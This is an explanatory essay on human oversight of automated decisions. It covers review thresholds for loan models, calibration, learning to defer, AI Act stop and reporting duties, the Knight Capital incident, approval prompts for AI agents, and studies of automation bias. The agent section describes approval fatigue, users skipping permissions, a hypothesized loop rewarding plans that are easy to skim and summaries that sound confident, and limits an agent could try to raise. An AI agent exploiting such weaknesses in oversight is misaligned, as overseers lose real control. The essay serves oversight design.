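Suppose a wrong decision costs a lender 2,000 euros, a review costs 40, and reviewers are wrong in 5 percent of cases. The confidence threshold is then 1 − 0.05 − 0.02, or 0.93. At that confidence, following the model and sending the case to a reviewer both have an expected cost of 140 euros, including the cost of mistakes. At 0.80, following the model has an expected cost of 400 euros, so review is cheaper. At 0.99, following the model has an expected cost of only 20 euros, and review would be both more expensive and more likely to result in a mistake.

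The formula also shows how far high stakes can justify a review. If a wrong decision costs 20,000 euros, the threshold rises only to 0.948, and however large the loss it never passes 0.95, because above that confidence the model is right more often than the reviewer. At the other end, with a loss below about 89 euros the threshold falls under 0.50 and no case is worth a review, since the favoured one of two outcomes always has a probability of at least 0.50. A bank that reviews every large loan must therefore believe either that its reviewers make fewer mistakes on large loans or that the model's stated confidence is too high. (Or it reviews them because the law requires it.)

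The derivation assumes that the stated confidence is accurate, that reviewers are equally reliable on every case, that the bank can buy as many reviews as it wants at the price r, and that a mistaken refusal costs as much as a mistaken approval. Reviewers are probably less reliable, though, on the hard cases that the trigger sends them.

That last assumption matters most to applicants. Suppose a mistaken refusal costs the bank 400 euros in lost interest but costs the applicant 2,000 in lost work. If the bank counts only its own loss, the formula gives a threshold for refusals of about 0.85, which is approximate because a reviewer can also err by approving a bad loan. If it counts the applicant's loss instead, the threshold is 0.93. By counting only its own loss, the bank therefore sends out every refusal with a confidence between 0.85 and 0.93 without review, and applicants never see that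 choice. A trigger for adverse outcomes is one way to correct for this. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) adds that methods that allow for unequal costs depend on cost information that organisations usually lack.

### Ten reviewers and 1,200 cases

Suppose the lender decides 10,000 cases a day and 1,200 of them fall below 0.93. Ten reviewers working eight hours each have 4,800 minutes in total, or four minutes a case. If a sound review takes twelve minutes, they can review only 400 of the 1,200 cases.

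Spreading the time evenly is a bad solution. If reviewers make mistakes in 20 percent of four-minute reviews (an invented figure), the threshold falls to about 0.79, even if the shorter review costs only a third as much. For every case between 0.80 and 0.93, the lender would be paying a reviewer who is more likely than the model to be wrong.

The lender would do better to choose 400 cases and review them properly. The expected saving from a review is (1 − p − h)L − r, so if the stakes are equal, the least confident cases should come first. If 400 cases fall below 0.85, that becomes the working threshold. The formula would give the same threshold if a review cost 200 euros instead of 40. The effective cost is higher because time spent on one file can't be spent on another. The lender can send out the other 800 decisions without review, at an expected cost of up to 160 euros more per case than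 with a sound review, or it can delay them. On these figures, it should hire twenty more reviewers.

Waiting also causes problems if a decision has a deadline, because a trigger can pick the right case and still send it to the reviewer with too little time left to review it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists delayed notification, insufficient reaction time and overload among the ways human involvement fails.

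Clyde argues that if an organisation had enough people to review decisions faithfully, it would not need automation. This is true if every decision is reviewed, which would take 250 people at this lender. The argument is much less convincing when a trigger sends only some cases to review, since 30 people could properly review the 1,200 uncertain ones. But this objection depends on how well the trigger selects cases.

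### Errors above the threshold

The other 8,800 cases go out without review. If 2 percent of them are wrong, 176 errors a day reach no reviewer.

If the model's average confidence on these 8,800 cases is 0.98, about 176 errors should be expected, so the errors need not mean that the model is broken. Reviewing all the cases would cost 352,000 euros a day, the same as the 176 errors cost, and reviewers who err in 5 percent of cases would make 440 mistakes of their own. According to the formula, the lender is right not to review these cases. But that conclusion depends on the 2 percent error rate, which nobody at the bank can know without reading some of the files.

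A random 1 percent sample is a very inefficient way to rescue individual applicants. It would contain 88 cases and, on average, about two of the errors, and on roughly one day in six it would contain no errors. Reviewing the sample at twelve minutes a file would also occupy more than two of the ten reviewers, leaving time for only 312 of the uncertain cases.

Sampling works much better as a way to measure the error rate. In twenty working days the reviewers would read 1,760 sampled files and find about 35 errors, enough to place the true error rate between roughly 1.3 and 2.7 percent. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) bases a method on this kind of measurement. Experts evaluate a set of the AI's answers, and the organisation uses the results to choose a rule that automates as much work as possible while controlling the error rate among the released answers. The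 paper also derives how many evaluations are enough and the minimum that any method needs.

### Calibration

The lender's 0.93 threshold depends on the model's probabilities being accurate. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, so that it is right in 95 percent of the cases to which it assigns 0.95. If it is right in only 88 percent of them, they should all go to a reviewer, but none will because 0.95 is above the threshold.

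Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no organisation has. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. They proposed separate thresholds for different outcomes.

The probabilities themselves can often be corrected. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, did this for GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model they used to check facts. They asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". They then sorted these scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. A lender could do the same with past loans whose outcomes it knows.

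A model can still treat one group badly when it is well calibrated on average. Suppose it assigns 0.95 to all the cases above the threshold and is right about 96 percent of employees but only 85 percent of the self-employed. If the self-employed make up a tenth of applicants, the overall accuracy is 94.9 percent and the model looks well calibrated. The courier would belong to the group for which the trigger works poorly. The lender can find this out only by checking calibration separately for the self-employed.

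Calibration is not enough for good routing either. A model that is right in 88 percent of cases and assigns each a confidence of 0.88 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing which cases to review. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They had GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rate its own confidence, then corrected the ratings using cases with known answers. On tasks that involved spotting deception, the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

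### Learning to defer

The threshold formula uses one error rate for all reviewers and cases. Learning to defer replaces that rate with an estimate for each case. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) traces the method to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues, which framed each case as a choice between the model's prediction and a human expert's. The model trains on cases where both the true answer and the expert's answer are known, and learns which kinds of case the expert handles better.

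Under the ideal rule in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the system should hand a case to the expert if the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the model's confidence. This is the lender's rule when h is specific to the case and review costs nothing.

Suppose the cost is included again and the model has a confidence of 0.90 on each of two applications. The first depends on handwritten invoices, which reviewers misjudge 3 percent of the time. The second depends on a pattern across hundreds of card payments, which reviewers misjudge 20 percent of the time. The threshold is 0.95 for the first application and 0.78 for the second, so only the first should go to a person. The fixed threshold of 0.93 would send both.

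The training data are hard to get. For most of the applicants it refuses, a bank never learns whether they would have repaid. Many methods also need every expert's answer for every training case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and Jesus, 2024) describes a fraud detection system that needs only one expert's answer per case. The system allows the two kinds of error to have different costs, and assigns cases to minimise the total cost within each analyst's daily limit. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. However, the nine analysts in each team were simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how real analysts would respond to the queue.

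Real reviewers' accuracy also varies during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from about 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. Their system tracks each reviewer's recent accuracy and sends fewer cases when it drops. With simulated reviewers modelled on three real image labellers, the system raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a version that ignored time. The gains were similar when Mou and colleagues replayed the labellers' actual answers, though for one of the three the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

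Mou and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this approach. When the reviewer tires, the model takes over more of the work, so human oversight shrinks even if the model is making the errors and oversight is needed. The system also observes the reviewer only on cases it sends him, so if it sends very few, it cannot detect that he has recovered after a break.

### Experiments with people

Agarwal and colleagues tested routing in an experiment on fact-checking. In the first stage, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia and were shown the AI's calibrated probability that each was true. When that probability was 0.5, participants were right about 62 percent of the time, so they added information the AI lacked. When it was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by copying the AI. They also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the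 AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely uncertain.

Leaving aside the cost of review, the experiment measured a confidence threshold between 0.67 and 0.69. This is much lower than the lender's 0.93 because the reviewers in the experiment were wrong far more than 5 percent of the time.

In the second stage, the researchers compared ways of dividing decisions between people and the AI. Accuracy was 74.9 percent when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people who saw the AI's probability decided the rest. Full automation would have been 73.3 percent accurate. When people decided every case, they were 72.3 percent accurate with the AI's help and 68.9 percent without it. Hiding the probability from the people who handled the uncertain cases made almost no difference, so the benefit came from choosing the right cases to send them. The researchers estimated that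 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some cases to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

Xu and colleagues found even less benefit. More than 420 online participants answered questions on subjects from graduate-level science to spotting a deceptive AI. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9 percent of the test questions, and the participants' majority answer was right on 49.9 percent. The best confidence-based routing reached 69.3 percent, but the study was far too small to distinguish a gain of 0.4 points from chance. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 percent of questions, so perfect routing could have added at most about nine points. On a set of questions where the AI was least confident, many of which were hard for everybody, it was right 37.7 percent of the time and unaided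 participants 28.4 percent.

The participants in both experiments were laypeople, and a credit officer should do better with a loan file than a layperson does with a physics problem. But expertise alone may not make a review worthwhile. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found experimentally that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, whereas contextual information that the AI did not have did. A case is therefore a good candidate for review when the reviewer can learn something that the model could not use, as with the courier's two addresses. The model's confidence measures how far the available data settle the question, and is at best an indirect sign of what is missing from the data.

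The mix of cases in the queue can also affect reviewers' accuracy. Pesenti and colleagues had 226 participants sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some saw an even mix and others saw 90 percent of one kind. Participants correctly identified about 72 percent of the smooth galaxies in the even mix, but only 62 percent when 90 percent of the galaxies were smooth. The same pattern appeared with non-smooth galaxies. The drop in accuracy on the more common kind was statistically significant, but the overall differences in accuracy between the groups were not.

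Earlier research on airport screening and mammography found the opposite, that people miss what they rarely see. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that their participants distrusted a long run of identical answers and wrongly switched. Officers who reacted the same way to a queue of mostly correct refusals would overturn some of the correct ones, while officers who reacted like airport screeners would miss the few wrongful refusals the bank set up the queue to catch. The galaxy participants did not know what mix to expect, so telling reviewers how the software selects their cases is an easy precaution, though the study did not test it.

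### When the data shift

A threshold that suits one year's applicants may not suit the next year's. Suppose a recession changes who applies for loans and why borrowers default. The model may become less confident, and the number of cases below the 0.93 threshold may double to 2,400. The ten reviewers would then have two minutes for each case, or could properly review only one in six, though the manager would at least see the queue growing.

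The model's confidence may also stay high while its accuracy falls. If the error rate above the threshold doubles from 2 to 4 percent, 352 errors a day go out without human review, and the queue looks the same as before. Gaube and colleagues assign the job of watching for this drift to people who study the system's results over days or weeks, because someone who handles one case at a time can't easily notice it. The random sample gives them the evidence they need, since over ten working days it would turn up about 35 errors instead of the 18 the bank expected, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

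Checking a sample of decisions for errors works only if reviewers can recognise one when they read the file. They can spot a mismatched address immediately, but a loan that looked sound may take a year to default, so a sample of this month's decisions will not reveal the error. Even if the sample shows that errors have doubled, reading more files would be a slow remedy, and somebody would still have to correct the model or stop using it.

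## Stopping a whole system and approving an AI agent's actions

The lender expected 18 errors in its random sample but found 35, so it knows that its model is getting worse. It now needs a system trigger. Before the trouble started, it should have decided which quantity to monitor, what limit to set, who may stop the system, what happens to applications while it is stopped, and who may restart it.

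Suppose the lender counts the errors in its sample over ten working days and stops the model if there are 22. A model with its normal error rate would reach that limit by chance in about one ten-day period in six, or roughly four times a year, and managers may well start to ignore the alarms. With a limit of 28, a false alarm happens about once in three years, but the trigger has about one chance in eleven of missing a doubled error rate in any ten-day period. Both limits are slow, since the software issues about 1,760 more wrong decisions than usual over ten days at the doubled rate.

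Other quantities give quicker warning. The share of applications refused each hour would reveal a broken data feed the same morning, because staff can count refusals without checking whether they were correct. But that share would stay normal if the model began refusing the wrong people at the usual rate.

More people should usually have the power to stop a system than to restart it. At the lender, a mistaken stop causes applicants some delay, whereas a mistaken restart repeats the fault. This reasoning holds only if there is a tolerable way to handle cases while the system is stopped. The lender's reviewers can handle only 400 of the 10,000 daily applications, so switching entirely to human review would leave 9,600 people waiting on the first day. The lender might do better to return to the previous version of the model, or to hold only the refusals. For an agency that pays benefits, stopping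 the payments could do more harm than the errors.

How a system restarts depends on why it stopped. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes an intervention from an emergency stop, which ends the process altogether. In one of his examples, a driver halts automatic parking while a group of preschoolers passes, and the car then carries on. Such an intervention is temporary by design, so the driver can't forget to switch back. A pause works well when the trouble lies outside the system. If the model itself is faulty, resuming automatically would bring the fault back, so someone must first confirm that the cause is gone.

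### Stopping and reporting under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a means of stopping high-risk systems but sets no numerical limit. Under Article 14(4)(e), in the European Commission's online text of *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state for a credit model, so the provider and the bank must do so.

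Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system by following the provider's instructions, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 26*. If the deployer has reason to consider that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act.

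"Reason to consider" is a vague limit. The lender would probably have such a reason if its extra errors fell mainly on one ethnic group, but this would be less clear if the errors were spread evenly. The article also doesn't specify when use may resume. Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in EU financial services law. This concession refers only to monitoring, so a bank would presumably still have to suspend a dangerous system.

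A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to health or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, triggers further duties. The deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under *Article 73*, the provider must report to the authority as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer became aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet know enough may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

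The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Patching a faulty credit model overnight might protect the next day's applicants but destroy the evidence of why earlier applicants were refused, while suspending the model protects applicants and preserves the evidence.

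Articles 14 and 26 are among the postponed high-risk duties, which are those in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is in a different chapter, and provisions that the amending law did not postpone apply from 2 August 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The reporting duty therefore seems to be in force already, but it may have little practical effect for now because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed.

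### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Fifteen days would be far too long in automated trading, where a fault can ruin a firm in a morning. In 2012 Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what went wrong at the firm on 1 August 2012.

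Knight's router was a program that split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had originally stopped Power Peg once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

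In late July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or software switch, that had once activated it. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

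The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. In about 45 minutes, the router turned the 212 parent orders Knight had received on that server into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight made up over half the trading, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

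Senior staff at Knight saw that something was wrong as a huge position built up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the firm had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order, and the monitoring screen neither displayed limits nor raised alerts. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so its technicians looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

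Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares bought and $3.15 billion in shares sold short. It eventually lost more than $460 million on them, an average of over $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight therefore had a monitored quantity, a limit and people watching, but nobody had clear instructions about when to disconnect the router. The SEC said Knight needed such instructions. The firm knew how to build an automatic stop, because it had one for certain strategies of one trading group.

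In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty. The order also censured the firm and required it to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight consented without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty was less than three percent of the trading loss, so the loss itself was most of the financial deterrent.

### Automatic limits and a yearly signature

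Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The SEC explained in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) why a human watching trades could not be enough. An algorithm could already place 1,000 orders a second. If it malfunctioned and repeatedly ordered 300 shares at 20 dollars each, a two-minute delay in noticing would let through 120,000 orders worth 720 million dollars. Orders therefore have to be checked before they reach the exchange.

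The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations at *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a credit or capital limit set in advance. The controls must also be reasonably designed to reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate another order. With limited exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

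The rule also makes the broker's chief executive answerable for the controls. The broker must review their effectiveness at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

At Knight, both the certification and the limits failed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a document stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, and the SEC held that this was not the same as certifying that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees who had signed similar statements to him believed the same. The more serious problem was the review that all nine relied on. Compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen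 if the router malfunctioned. Having to sign a certification can give a chief executive a strong reason to ask questions, but it could not make him ask one that nobody at Knight had thought of.

How well an automatic limit works depends on where it is set. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, says in *Market Access Rule* that it still finds firms with limits too loose for their business. Some also lack adequate procedures for raising a limit during the day and ensuring that a temporary increase ends.

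FINRA recommends hard blocks for some orders and soft blocks for others. A hard block rejects an order, while a soft block holds it until an employee reviews it and decides whether to release it. An employee who releases an order has to write down why, and FINRA recommends that a supervisor then check whether the reasons were good enough. The soft block is in effect a case trigger inside a system that otherwise runs without people.

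Other organisations can't copy the trading rule wholesale, because a broker that blocks an order usually does little harm, while a welfare agency that blocks a payment may leave somebody without food. But they can copy the principle that a limit should act on the system directly instead of showing a warning that somebody has to notice.

### What an agent should ask permission for

An AI agent is software that takes many actions in sequence to complete a task, usually with a language model choosing each step. Suppose the courier's bank uses one to prepare loan files. It reads the application, orders a credit report, emails the applicant for a missing bank statement, updates the customer's record and sends the letter. Each action could be wrong, and later ones build on earlier ones. The bank can make the agent stop for a person's approval, and it has several ways to decide when.

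The simplest way to decide which actions need approval is by type. The agent may read files freely but needs approval to send an email or spend money. This rule is easy to program, but it requires the same approval for a reminder about a missing statement as for a refusal letter, since both are emails.

A better rule is to require approval for actions the bank can't undo. The agent may draft a letter without approval, because an employee can delete the draft, but needs approval to send it. But whether the bank can undo an action depends partly on its own preparations. It can restore an overwritten record only if it kept a copy and somebody notices the change before another decision relies on the new version.

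A third rule sets the agent's permission scope, which is what it may do without approval. For example, the agent could work on this applicant's file and spend up to 50 euros on reports, but it would have to ask before opening another customer's file or spending more. This keeps a fault from spreading beyond the scope but doesn't prevent mistakes within it, such as entering the wrong income in the applicant's file.

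A bank can let the agent act without approval only if an action is of a permitted type, reversible and within scope, but each of these conditions adds requests for approval.

### Counting the prompts

If an agent requests approval for one action in four, a task of 20 actions produces 5 prompts, a task of 200 produces 50, and a task of 2,000 produces 500. At 20 seconds per prompt, a person needs less than two minutes to answer the prompts for the first task, about 17 minutes for the second, and 2 hours 47 minutes for the third. A person supervising three agents on 2,000-action tasks would need more than eight hours.

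Twenty seconds is also optimistic late in a long task. To judge the 400th prompt, the user has to know what the agent is trying to do and what it has done so far, so a proper review probably takes longer as the task goes on. The agent also has to wait for each answer. Users therefore have two good reasons to approve quickly or switch the prompts off, and both get stronger as agents take on longer tasks.

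Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) that lack of time is only part of the problem. Users of agents have to get their own work done while supervising the software that does it. They approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". The paper cites a 2026 post in which the AI company Anthropic presents an automatic mode for its coding agent as "a safer way to skip permissions". The post's title suggests that skipping permissions was common enough for the company to design for it.

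The second step of their argument is that people who leave a task to software get less practice at it and lose track of the details, so they become worse at spotting the rare case that needs them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues apply it to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train later versions on it. If the users were tired, the training would reward plans that are easy to skim and summaries that sound confident, which would weaken oversight further.

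Some of these steps have more support than others. Research on automation documented loss of attention and skill long before AI agents existed, and the paper also cites early studies and first-hand accounts from people who supervise coding agents. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, which the paper calls "potential". The paper gives good reasons to expect oversight of agents to deteriorate, but it is a position paper with no experiment of its own, so it does not measure how much oversight deteriorates.

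One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a longer plan. They partly accept a second objection, that better tools would solve the problem. Explanations and logs help, but a tired user may not read them, and an explanation can be wrong.

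### Fewer approvals, better placed

Suppose only 20 of the 2,000 actions in the longest task are irreversible or outside the agent's scope. If the agent asks for approval on only those, the user can spend more than eight minutes on each in the same 2 hours 47 minutes, which is long enough to open the file, read the letter and phone the applicant.

Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend reserving expert attention, which they treat as scarce, for decisions that need human judgement. Software can check mechanical points first, such as whether a required document is present. For a consequential step, the agent could offer several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject, or the user could record an opinion before seeing the agent's. These measures deliberately slow each approval, so they are workable only when there are few prompts, such as 20 rather than 500.

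They also suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the user all the changes at once, which makes it easier to see whether they fit together. For this to prevent harm, the agent has to work on a copy until the user approves. If it changes live records and sends emails as it works, the user reviews those actions only after they have taken effect.

Fixed limits, like those used in trading, can control some risks that approval prompts control poorly. A bank could cap how many records an agent may change in an hour and how much it may spend in a day, and halt the agent automatically when it reaches either cap. These limits work without anyone having to stay alert. The agent should not be able to raise them, for much the same reason that Rule 15c3-5 keeps a broker's limits under the broker's own control.

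Asking for fewer approvals works only if the bank chooses the right actions for users to approve. Under the old arrangement, a careless user might have caught a bad action by luck, but nobody will see one that the bank has wrongly classed as harmless. The bank could easily make that mistake with ordering a credit report, which is cheap, routine and within the agent's scope, yet the courier's refusal began with a credit report that contained somebody else's missed payments.

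## What reviewers catch and what they miss

Sending the right cases to a person helps only if that person notices when the output is wrong. Many governments have assumed that reviewers will notice. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and other documents that tell officials how to oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the output, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

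Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them, which is to correct errors and biases and to adapt decisions to individual circumstances. He says the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable. His example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges who are sentencing a defendant consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether the defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias in the program's scores but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score if it may accompany only sentences that judges would have passed anyway.

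Much of the second claim depends on the first, which researchers can test. Green's survey counts policies and does not test it, but he cites other studies that describe two opposite failures, in which reviewers accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often reject an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial and detain him, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A measure that reduces one kind of mistake may increase the other.

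In 2019 Green and Yiling Chen also ran an experiment in which online participants predicted whether defendants would get into trouble before their trials, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Green reports that such advice can make predictions more accurate, but that people usually depart from it in the wrong cases. Participants in the experiment also showed racial bias in how they used the score. They were laypeople, though, and knew less about the defendants than a judge would.

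All of this research is at least four years old, and some dates from the 1990s. Findings about human attention probably go out of date slowly. But how much a reviewer can add depends on how good the system is, so findings about reviewers' contribution to older, weaker algorithms are mainly of historical interest.

### Professionals who knew the system was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money.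 The professionals earned more when the applicants they chose had performed better.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

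Without a model, the professionals favoured women and Germans. Those who used the fair model did not favour women but still favoured Germans. Those who used the generic model favoured men, and Italians also did worse. The warning therefore did not stop the professionals from shifting towards the model's bias.

The professionals often did not follow the model, however. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the model, but those with a model earned no more than those without one.

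The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is right about the experiment, but the professionals had little chance to do better. They saw six characteristics of each applicant and could not phone the applicant or open a file. The researchers had deliberately limited the models to the same six. The professionals were also paid to pick good performers, not to check the model. The EDPS describes the study as "field experiments", but it took place online and no real job or loan depended on it.

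Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that reviewing decisions might be no easier in a real office. They saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for guidance on when to override a system and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

Reviewers reading X-rays have much more to go on because they can see the evidence themselves. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

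The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81 and 25 percent for the moderately experienced, and 82 and 46 percent for the very experienced. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced misrated more than half of those mammograms. The study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may come from the help that right suggestions gave. The study was also small, and nobody's treatment depended on the ratings.

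A later study recorded where readers looked. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. Readers also looked at these images less often and for less time, so to some extent they failed to gather the evidence against the AI, rather than weighing it and rejecting it.

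### When the combination still works better

These results seem to conflict with those of the largest trial of AI in breast screening, a Swedish trial called MASAI with almost 106,000 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, in which two people read each image. Both groups of readers correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women, and the reading workload was 44 percent lower with AI support.

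The two sets of results are compatible, as an example shows. Suppose readers find 71 percent of cancers without AI, 90 percent when the AI marks the cancer (an invented figure) and 39 percent when the AI misses it. If the AI misses one cancer in ten, readers who use it find about 85 percent overall, so women are better off. The AI would have to miss more than a third of cancers for readers to do better without it. But when the AI does miss a cancer, readers are much less likely to find it than they would be without AI.

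The Swedish trial therefore shows that AI can improve on people, but it does not address Green's first claim, which is about whether people can correct AI. A hospital may reasonably adopt the AI based on the trial, but it should not tell patients that the radiologist will catch what the AI misses.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from correct advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors working through written cases scored 76 percent with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. OpenAI released that model in 2023, so its score is dated, but the trial still shows that giving an expert a better system does not ensure that the expert uses it well.

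### The call screeners in Allegheny County

The best evidence against Green's first claim comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county to report suspected child abuse or neglect, staff consult the Family Screening Tool to help them decide whether to investigate the family. The tool predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. A software fault made it display some wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges that staff overrode many of the errors.

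That study counted a score as "wrong" if it differed from the one the tool would have given had it worked properly. The study therefore shows that staff resisted miscalculated scores, but not that they could tell which children were in danger when the tool worked as intended.

Having information besides the score probably helped the staff most. They knew what the caller had said, and they could compare a surprising score with what the county already knew about the family. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had only the information the model had, and the radiologists looked at the same image that the AI had supposedly analysed. A miscalculated score also tends to conflict with other facts, like the two addresses in the courier's file. Systematic bias is harder to notice because each biased output may look ordinary.

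It could also matter that the county's staff were doing their real job, with real families at stake, and that people had screened such calls before the tool existed. One study of one county can't separate these explanations. It does show that reviewers sometimes correct a system, but Green's claim is that they can't do so *reliably*.

### Why errors get past reviewers

Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, the reviewer does nothing because the system gave no warning, as when readers missed cancers that the AI had not marked. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong output despite evidence against it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people received training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

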